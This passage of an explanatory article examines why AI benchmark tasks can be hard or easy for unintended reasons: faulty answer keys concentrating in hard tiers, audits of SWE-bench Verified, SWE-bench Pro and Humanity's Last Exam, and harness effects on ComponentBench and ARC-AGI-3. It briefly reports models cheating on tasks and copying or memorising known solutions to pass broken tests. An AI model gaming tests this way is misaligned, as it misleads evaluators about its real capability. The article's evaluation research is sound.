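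The researcher compared these ratings with how much better or worse four models, two from Anthropic's Claude Opus series and two from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, did on each task than human completion time predicted. If a model's curve predicted a 60% chance of success on a task and the model passed 40% of its attempts, the difference was −20 points. The researcher averaged these differences across the four models to measure how unexpectedly hard each task was for AI.

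Hardly any factor was related to that measure. The three factors the researcher had named in advance as most promising all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the wrong direction. Among the other factors, only the sufficiency of known approaches was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three metrics.

The null result doesn't show that human time captures everything that makes a task hard for a model. The researcher still believes that models are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and attributes the result mostly to the method and the narrow range of tasks, which were all software tasks with automatic scoring. The scores are also noisy, because a model that cheats gets zero even on a task it could have solved honestly. The analysis looked only at the differences that remained after accounting for human time, so if tasks that need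 new ideas also take people longer, the curves already account for part of that effect. Longer tasks are harder for models on average, but these ratings did little to explain why some are harder than their length suggests.

### Examining failures in the top tier

Solvers should also fail for the reason the tier was designed to be hard. In the AgentCE-Bench tasks with the most decoys, a struggling agent should submit timetables that satisfy every slot but break an overall limit. If it runs out of steps instead, the decoys might not be the obstacle. The benchmark stops an agent after 600 steps, and MiniMax M2.1 used 454 on average, so it probably ran out of steps on some attempts.

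Zhong and colleagues designed SkillLearnBench around tasks for which agents lack the right procedure, but they found unexpected kinds of failure in individual tasks. In one task, the agent counts coins, enemies and turtles in video game footage by matching small reference images against frames of the video. Skills from three AI generation methods each gave a pass rate of 20%. The one-shot skills, for example, described the right procedure but left the agent to choose how close a match had to be. Skills from a fourth method included working values for the matching threshold and the minimum distance between two matches, and the pass rate rose to 53%. Skills written by people reached 40%. These rates are rough because the task has just five variants, but much of its difficulty seems to lie in finding suitable settings rather than in knowing the procedure.

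In another task, the agent adjusts a simulation of a lake until its temperatures match real measurements. Agents passed at most 17% of the time with AI-written skills that described this process correctly, compared with 80% with human-written skills that included code to search for the right settings. Without that code, agents made calculation errors or reached the limit of 100 turns or 30 minutes. If the task were meant to measure knowledge of the procedure, most of this difficulty would be unintended.

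### Whether an easy task is easy by structure

Easy tiers need checking too, because a task can be easy by accident. For example, the Lisbon task would be easy if the booking tool showed free seats only on the 14th.

Zhong and colleagues excluded tasks that agents could already do without a skill. In one, the agent had to find fake references in a bibliography, which looked structurally easy because the agent only had to look up each reference and compare it with what it found. Before excluding such a task, they made three checks. They built variants with different data, in case the original data happened to be simple. They rephrased and shortened the instructions, in case the wording had helped. They also tried awkward inputs, which for the bibliography were posters and blog posts that are hard to find through Google Scholar. If the agent still succeeded, they concluded that the task's simplicity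 was "structural rather than incidental".

The tasks they kept had to pass a similar test in reverse, in which the agent did badly on every variant. One unlucky phrase or file is therefore unlikely to be responsible for the poor results. But neither test can detect a cause that all the variants share. For example, an over-strict checker would make every variant hard, and an answer file left in the agent's folder would make every variant easy.

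### Whether the tiers still separate current models

Tiers that separate models can stop doing so within months. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that all the tested models together, over many runs, would probably solve less than 70% of the problems. The later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

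That 12-point gap could plausibly be due to chance, because Tier 4 had only 48 problems in that test, which gives the gap a standard error of about 7.6 points. The order reversed on the problems whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the 53 such problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 55% of the 20 in Tier 4, though these samples are small. All these results predate June 2026, when Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

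On the corrected version, the best models solve nearly every problem in Tier 4. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard, lists Epoch AI's own tests from September 2026, in which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the second score as 98% and describes the tier as saturated. Two of the 43 problems in Tier 4 are public and don't count towards the score, so GPT-6 Astra missed one problem out of 41. Because no model can score above 100% on Tiers 1 to 3, Tier 4 can be at most about two points harder than those tiers for GPT-6 Astra, and no harder for GPT-6.1 Sol. The tiers therefore no longer separate levels of difficulty for these models. Tier 4 can still separate weaker models from one another, as scores on the leaderboard range from 0% to 100%.

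AgentCE-Bench left models more room to improve. Yang and colleagues tested 13 models, whose scores ranged from 0.6% to 84.9%. All were open models from early 2026 or before, and today's leading models would probably do better. If those models solve the current timetables, the benchmark's designers can generate larger ones with more decoys, whereas a harder FrontierMath tier would require mathematicians to write new problems.

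## Faulty tasks and why they gather in the hardest tier

When benchmark builders fill the hardest tier with tasks that models fail, they collect broken tasks along with hard ones. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are broken in a way that makes every solver fail, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. As models improve, they solve more of the 900 sound tasks, but the 100 broken ones stay unsolved and make up a growing share of the failures.

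| Sound tasks solved | Sound tasks left unsolved | Broken tasks left unsolved | Broken share of all unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

If b is the share of tasks that are broken and s is the share of sound tasks that a model solves, then:

broken share of unsolved tasks = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, they account for few of the failures while models still fail half of the sound tasks. Once models solve 95% of the sound tasks, most of the remaining failures come from faulty ones. A new benchmark built from the 145 tasks in the last row would start with more than twice as many faulty tasks as sound ones.

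### Wrong labels among the images that every model fails

In practice, models sometimes pass a broken task, so not every faulty task lands in the hardest tier. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how strongly faults gather among the hardest images in ImageNet, a set of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories. Researchers have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels in any selection of them. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one common model misclassified, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 models misclassified.

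Another 26% of those 1,892 images had a correct label but showed several objects, so a model could be marked wrong for naming a different object in the picture. Only 11% were images that a builder of a hard benchmark wants, with a correct label and a single object that no model could name.

Guo's figures imply that only about a fifth of the mislabelled images were failed by all 66 models. On each of the others, at least one model gave the same wrong label as the answer key and was marked correct. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images were failed by every model, so most of the images that every model failed were mislabelled.

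Human checks after the selection can remove many of the faulty tasks. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects from photographs that a model had misclassified. An annotator who relabelled a sample of 200 images for Guo, without seeing any model's answers, found 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The annotator couldn't decide on 60 of the images, so the true share may be higher.

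Removing the faults also doesn't remove all the difficulty. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 models got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. These models scored 22% on the full set and 44% on the 444 images that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object.

### Human screening and SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of faulty tasks in a benchmark for AI agents is SWE-bench, the 2023 benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. Each task comes from an issue that developers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the issue and the code, and it passes if its changes pass hidden tests from the developers' own fix. Those tests can require details that aren't in the issue. In one task, the issue is that a program ignores a setting called "copy", but the test requires a warning in the exact words the developers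 settled on in a discussion the agent can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task for vague instructions and unfair tests, and OpenAI removed every task in which at least one of them reported a severe problem, 68.3% of the total. The rule is strict enough that if each developer wrongly flagged 20% of sound tasks, independently of the others, it would remove 49% of them. OpenAI accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident in the 500 it kept.

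GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The rise alone doesn't show that the removed tasks were broken, because the screening also reduced the share of long tasks. By the developers' estimates, about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of those that OpenAI kept.

Changing the mix of short and long tasks can raise a score by itself. Suppose an agent solves 40% of short tasks and 5% of long ones. If half of the tasks are short, it scores 22.5%. If 90% are short, it scores 36.5%, even though it is no better at either kind and no faults have been removed.

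OpenAI therefore compared scores within each category of estimated time. If the screening had only shifted the mix towards short tasks, the score within each category would have stayed the same. Scores within categories did stay roughly the same for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset chosen to be easier. For SWE-bench Verified, they rose, most clearly in the two shortest categories, which contained the most tasks.

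This is better evidence than the overall rise because it compares tasks of similar length. It isn't conclusive, since tasks in the same category can differ in other ways. The developers may have removed some tasks that were hard but fair, such as a vague issue that a careful engineer could interpret by reading the surrounding code. If GPT-4o had failed all the removed tasks, removing them would have raised its score to about 50%. The smaller actual rise implies that it solved roughly 8% of them.

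The screening also suggests that long tasks have more faults even before anyone selects the tasks that models fail. OpenAI kept as many of the tasks over an hour as it could, but only 45 of roughly 380 (12%) passed the screening, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. A larger change to a program usually comes with more tests, and any of them might require something that the issue left out.

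### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its models from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a separate team rechecked every fault the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

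In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail from the original. For example, one set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too broad and checked for things the agent was never asked to do. One of these tasks came from a fix for three separate issues, but the instructions described only one. The remaining 7 had other faults.

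The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and all of them passed the 2024 screening. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. If all of those are sound, faults are 3.6 times as common among the tasks that o3 struggled with as in the whole benchmark.

Some models passed broken tasks because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions don't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from the software's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of the original fixes for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting scores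 on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, but they also come from the history of real software projects. On its 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

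OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. It then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

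Both reviews found overly strict tests, instructions that left out something the tests required, and instructions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. They also found low-coverage tests, which check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the fault types from the agent review in 74% of cases. The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

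Both reviews began with the same 286 tasks, so their agreement is not evidence about the other 445. The engineers also worked on tasks that the filter had already flagged as suspicious, although they formed their own view of each one before reading the automated analysis.

Many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro don't stop models from passing. If 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass them, no score could exceed 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Low-coverage tests may account for some of these passes, and copying for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking organisation Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the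 benchmark.

### Wrong answer keys in hard question sets

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many fields, shows the selection effect in question-and-answer benchmarks. The team kept only questions that leading models failed. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went to human reviewers, who did not have to check a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

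A question with a wrong answer key easily passes such a filter, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key that no model matched, those 3,500 would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed.

Estimates of the error rate depend on the subject and the standard of proof. When Phan and colleagues had experts check a sample of 300 questions, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was 18%, or 25% if a single expert's disagreement was enough. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared the biology and chemistry answers with published research and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading.

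In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole benchmark. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the corrections affected only the worked explanation, which doesn't count towards the score. Most of the faulty answers were simply wrong. For example, one question asked how often a language model would accept words proposed by an identical copy of itself. The answer key gave a rate below 1, because real hardware introduces small numerical differences, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

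Seven models originally scored between 8% and 20% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer was later changed. After the corrections, they scored between 43% and 52%. Each model did at least as well on these questions as on the corrected benchmark overall, so the questions had looked exceptionally hard mainly because of their errors. Supplying a missing condition can also make a question easier as well as fairer, which may explain some of the rise.

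Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found even fewer real failures in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong on every attempt. They blamed a faulty question or answer key in 57.2% of cases, a grader that rejected a correct answer in 38%, and the model in only 4.8%. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent √6P/18. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, 86 of the 98 failed questions were faulty, and the model was to blame for 8.

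Reviewing only failed questions can't explain all of this. Ansari and colleagues also reviewed questions from two other advanced physics benchmarks, regardless of how the model had done. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and in 21 of the 56 they reviewed from CritPt. Questions at the edge of a field are hard to state completely and hard to check.

Errors also spread when builders reuse questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants.

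### Auditing passes as well as failures

Reviewing only the tasks that models fail finds faults that lower scores but misses faults that raise them, such as lenient tests and memorised solutions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites UTBoost, a project that added tests to SWE-bench and exposed incorrect solutions the benchmark had accepted. In some agent benchmarks, even an agent that does nothing can pass.

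The objection doesn't weaken OpenAI's finding about the 138 tasks, which concerns only whether the remaining failures were the model's fault. It matters more for corrected scores and for estimates of how many tasks in a benchmark are faulty. Dropping failed tasks also raises a model's score, whatever the reason for dropping them.

A fair audit therefore samples both passed and failed tasks. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and auditors review 50 passes and 50 failures chosen at random.

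| Original result | Tasks | Reviewed | Wrongly scored in the sample | Estimated wrongly scored in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Failed | 100 | 50 | 30 | 60 |

The original score is 80%. Auditors who checked only the failures would turn 60 of them into passes and raise the score to 92%. Auditors who checked both groups would also turn 40 passes into failures and get 84%. Faults are six times as common among the failures, but there are four times as many passes, so even a low fault rate among the passes changes the score noticeably. The estimate of 40 is also less certain than the estimate of 60, with a standard error of about 17 tasks, so auditors should use any spare time to review more passes.

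Automated reviewers make it practical to check whole benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where tasks often need complicated environments or scoring that depends on judgement.

Agreement among models can help auditors decide where to look first. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. In three examples, the models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. One of these questions referred to a figure that the dataset didn't contain. But models can share a mistake. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 of 48 runs gave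 the same wrong value for a problem about gravity. An auditor who replaced the answer key with the models' majority answer would have introduced an error into a sound question.

### Hiding the outcome and reporting agreement

Reviewers who know that a strong model failed a task have reason to suspect that the task is faulty. The students who reviewed the 250 physics questions saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, and the model had failed every question in their set. A fairer procedure would mix passed and failed tasks and hide the results from reviewers. Each reviewer would first read the instructions, the answer key and the tests, and record whether a solver who did the work correctly would pass.

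Reviewers who never see models' attempts can miss faults that those attempts would reveal. Three developers had approved each of the 82 SWE-bench Verified tasks that later proved faulty. After recording their first judgement, reviewers should therefore see several attempts without the scores and decide for themselves which are correct. Comparing their decisions with the scores then shows whether the tests reject correct attempts or accept incorrect ones.

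Auditors can check for some faults by running the task. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench, requires a known correct solution to pass reliably within the benchmark's time limit. Auditors can also submit a solution with a deliberate mistake, which should fail.

At least two people should review each task independently, and the audit should report how often they agreed before discussing it. In the physics audit, pairs of reviewers chose the same one of three labels for 71.4% of the questions that two people reviewed, and a third reviewer settled the rest. If both reviewers had chosen labels at random, in the proportions of the final results, they would have agreed 47% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreements may have been about whether to blame the question or the grader, which matters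 less for judging the model. An audit should therefore also report how often reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault.

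## Difficulty that comes from the interface and the test setup

Even when a task has clear instructions, a correct answer key and fair tests, a capable model can fail it because the harness limits the information the model receives, the actions it can take or the history it keeps. The model may also run out of steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Changing any of these conditions can change the score even though the problem stays the same.

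If the harness in the Lisbon task showed the assistant one page of the airline's policy per step and ended the attempt after 30 steps, an assistant that read all 40 pages before acting would always fail. If the harness kept only the ten latest messages, an assistant that asked for the date and then read a dozen pages would no longer see the customer's answer. Neither failure would show that the assistant doesn't ask for missing information. A step limit would belong in the test if the designers claimed to measure how efficiently an assistant handles requests.

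### The same web page through three interfaces

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the interface on 2,910 short web tasks, such as setting a slider or picking a date. The tasks cover 97 types of page component. In one task, the page shows three similar tables labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros and then click that table's own Apply button. A program checks the final state of the page.

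A language model wrote the specifications and a coding agent built the pages. A person then performed each task twice to confirm that it was possible. Guan and colleagues kept the shorter recording for reference and corrected any broken tasks they found. The person needed a median of two steps and an average of 4.8 seconds per task.

Six models attempted the tasks in the same harness, with a limit of 20 steps. There were three interfaces. The first gave the agent a screenshot and a text description of the page's elements, and the agent picked elements by ID. The second gave it a screenshot with a number drawn on each element, and it again picked by ID. The third gave it a plain screenshot, and it had to give the coordinates of each click.

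| Model | Screenshot and text, IDs | Numbered screenshot, IDs | Plain screenshot, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

The interface affects the ranking as well as the scores. GPT-5 mini did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with the text description but 35 points worse with coordinates. These results come from single runs, but when Guan and colleagues repeated some of the runs on 278 tasks, overall scores changed by at most 1.4 points.

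The numbered screenshots help show where each model had difficulty. GPT-5 mini lost only 4.6 points when numbers replaced the text and another 29.6 when it had to give coordinates, so its main problem seems to be locating things on the screen. Qwen3-VL lost 22.6 points at the first change and 3.9 at the second, which suggests that it relied on the text. The comparison is imperfect because the numbers also add clutter, which may be why GPT-5.4 did worst with them.

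Whether the coordinates add unintended difficulty depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Agents should have to find things on the screen if the benchmark tests operating software as people see it, but not necessarily if it tests following requests to filter invoices. Neither interface is easier for every task. The models usually passed with the text and usually failed with coordinates on 123 tasks, but they usually failed with the text and usually passed with coordinates on 52 others.

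### Designed difficulty and the finished page

Each specification in ComponentBench included a difficulty tier and ratings on seven aspects of difficulty, such as the precision a task requires and the number of similar items the agent must tell apart. But a task's difficulty can change when the page is built. A menu may cover the button the agent needs, or the buttons may turn out smaller than planned.

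Guan and colleagues replayed the human recording on every finished page and extracted 24 features, including the size of the smallest target, the spacing around it and the number of options. Replaying the recording opens menus and panels that a single snapshot would miss. Sixteen features come from the page itself and eight from general information about the type of component. A program scales each feature from 0 to 1, averages the features for each aspect, and converts the averages into new ratings from 1 to 5.

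Guan and colleagues call the result "realized difficulty", but it describes the page's structure rather than how often solvers succeed. They give no figure for how closely the new ratings agree with the original ones, so their results don't show how often construction changed a task's difficulty.

They compared the original labels with the agents' failures. Pass rates fell from each tier to the next with every interface. Between the easiest and hardest tiers, the rate dropped from 87.7% to 71.4% with the text description and from 83.0% to 49.5% with coordinates. The tiers are in the right order, but about half of the drop with coordinates disappears when agents get the text and IDs. Of the seven aspects, required precision had the strongest correlation with failure (0.44). The need to tell similar items apart, the intended main obstacle in the invoice task, had the weakest (0.09).

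Clutter on the page hurt agents mainly when they had to use coordinates. A medium amount lowered the average score by 14.3 points with coordinates and by 0.2 points with the text description. The cluttered and clean tasks were different, and the model that wrote the specifications had instructions to use clutter to make tasks harder, so the cluttered tasks might have been harder in other ways too. But agents did the same tasks with the text description and their average score barely fell, which makes this less likely. GPT-5.4 did better with coordinates on clean pages (86.1%, against 81.6% with text) but better with text on pages with medium clutter (82.3%, against 72.6% with coordinates).

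### Errors of perception in reasoning puzzles

A model's score on an abstract reasoning benchmark can also depend on how well it perceives images. In ARC-style puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few example pictures and applies it to a new one. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) separated perception from reasoning by splitting the task into stages. A model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so the descriptions could not reveal the rule. A model then worked out the rule from the descriptions alone.

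The researchers used three sets of puzzles (Mini-ARC, ACRE and Bongard-LOGO) to compare this with the usual method, in which one model sees all the pictures at once. They concluded that most of the models' difficulty came from perception. After reading the models' reasoning on failed puzzles, they attributed about 80% of the failures to perception errors.

The 80% share depends on judgement, since a model that misreads a picture may also have reasoned badly about it. Describing a picture also takes some reasoning, because the model has to decide which shapes form an object. The share applies only when models receive pictures, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in the same series, gives them each scene as text.

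### Permitted actions and step limits

Guan and colleagues also ran the six models in Browser-Use, a separate harness that gives agents more information about the page's code. It allows up to four actions per step, so agents can take up to 80 actions within the 20-step limit instead of 20. Every model scored 7.8 to 18.2 points higher than its average with the other three interfaces. On drag-and-drop tasks, however, the models scored 24 points lower, because the harness can't reproduce some real drags. An agent might identify the right place for a card on a planning board but have no action that moves it there.

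The step limit also affects scores. GPT-5.4 passed 90.4% of the tasks with Browser-Use, but only 40.6% within the number of steps the person had needed. GPT-5 mini, using coordinates, passed 48.9%, but only 19.0% within the person's step count. Setting the limit at that count could have cut both scores by more than half, although the agents might have taken fewer steps if they had known about the limit. Raising the limit above 20 steps would probably change scores less, because over half of the failed attempts that Guan and colleagues analysed ended with the agent repeating the same actions.

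Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a similar effect on a coding evaluation. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, its token limits and the environments in which the agents' code runs. When it retested key models, their scores "improved significantly", although the benchmark still had its faulty tests. Epoch AI made all three changes together and gives no before-and-after scores, so the effect of each is unknown.

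Models now reach Epoch AI's token limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop. Benchmark builders can check whether a limit is causing failures by recording how many attempts end at it. If few do, the limit can't account for much of the failure rate, though a model that is shown its remaining budget may still cut its work short.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

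In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether limits of this kind explained a failure of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested these models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Another is River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together.

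Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The Apple team concluded that the models had a basic limit in their reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen attributed the models' failures to the test setup. The models had to list every move, and a tower of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for fifteen discs. If each move takes ten tokens, that answer is about 328,000 tokens long, and the models could write only 64,000. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple team had included such puzzles and marked the models as failing them. When Lawsen asked several models for a program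 that would print the fifteen-disc solution, they did well, although this might show only that they remembered a textbook algorithm.

The output limit can't explain the whole collapse. At ten tokens a move, a solution for twelve discs would still fit within 64,000 tokens. A solution for ten discs would take only about 10,000, yet the models were already failing at around ten discs. One of them also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves.

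Even without an output limit, longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly 99.9% of the time. It would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight discs (255 moves), 36% with ten (1,023 moves), and less than 2% with twelve (4,095 moves), even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. This difficulty is intended if the puzzle is meant to test accuracy over thousands of steps, but not if it is meant to test understanding of the method.

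Later experiments supported each side in part. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so no single answer had to contain every move. They still struggled at about eight discs, but they succeeded on solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) then completed a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its harness prompted models for one move at a time and used votes among repeated answers to catch mistakes. This shows that models can carry out the steps reliably when software keeps track of the puzzle, but not that a model could manage the whole solution alone.

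### Memory and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, explained the difference between the standard and Provider Adapter harnesses in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

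The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness across six reasoning settings, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter, so the amount of reasoning mattered much more in the standard harness. There, the model did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than on the low setting (17.5%), possibly because without private reasoning it writes more of its reasoning in notes, which the harness keeps.

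OpenAI had already argued that its models' low scores were mostly a product of the harness. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. Part of OpenAI's argument is that it trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its products.

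OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra confirm that the harness has a large effect. ARC Prize still defends the standard harness, saying that it supplies all the information needed to solve each game and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed by choosing what to write down. It also wants to compare developers' models under the same conditions, as it said in its July reply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

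The choice of harness affects which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* puts GPT-6.2 ahead, with 100.00% against 97.72%, but apparently each model was run with its developer's adapter.

Comparing scores from different harnesses also exaggerates progress. The same table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, without naming the harness. The difference is 92 points, but the gain on the standard harness was about 55. The harness alone doesn't explain the result either, contrary to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's own test and scored only 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

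### Whether a capable person would also be stopped

Designers can decide whether an obstacle is intended by asking whether it would also stop a person who has the capability the score is supposed to measure. A human agent who is good at asking for missing details would still fail the Lisbon task if reading the policy used up all 30 steps, so the step limit is unintended if the benchmark is meant to measure asking. Someone who understands the Tower of Hanoi could easily make a mistake while writing out 32,767 moves, so failing at that size is poor evidence that a model doesn't understand the puzzle.

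For ARC-AGI-3, the adapter is the better choice if the score is meant to compare how efficiently people and models learn new games. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and AI systems the same procedure. But people remember their reasoning between moves. Someone who forgot it after every move and had only brief notes would probably play worse, however quickly they normally learned. The standard harness better suits a narrower claim about learning a game while deciding what to record.

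The person in this test should face the same conditions as the model. In ComponentBench, people needed two steps or fewer for nine types of component on which agents succeeded less than 60% of the time, including sliders and the dividers between panels. In one failed attempt, an agent found the correct bar but could not drag it to 42%, because the scale was only about 100 pixels wide. People do this easily with a mouse, which suggests that the agents lack a skill, but the harness also showed the agents no cursor, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered their scores. A fairer comparison would give people still screenshots without a cursor and make them type coordinates. If they also missed 42%, the interface would explain at least part of the failure.

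## Removing information a solver should need

Researchers use audits and interface comparisons to find obstacles that shouldn't be in a task. They can also check whether an intended obstacle is there by removing information a solver should need and running the task again. If the solver still passes, the task doesn't require that information or the skill of using it.

In the Lisbon task, testers could stop the simulated customer from giving the date. An assistant that still books the 14th must have got the date some other way, perhaps from the booking tool, so passing the task is not evidence that it asks for missing information.

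### The rule, and a test of it on ten reading datasets

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, put the rule formally. Let f be a model, x a task, y its correct answer, and s a change that removes what a particular skill works on. If

f(x) = y and f(s(x)) = y

then x can be solved without that skill.

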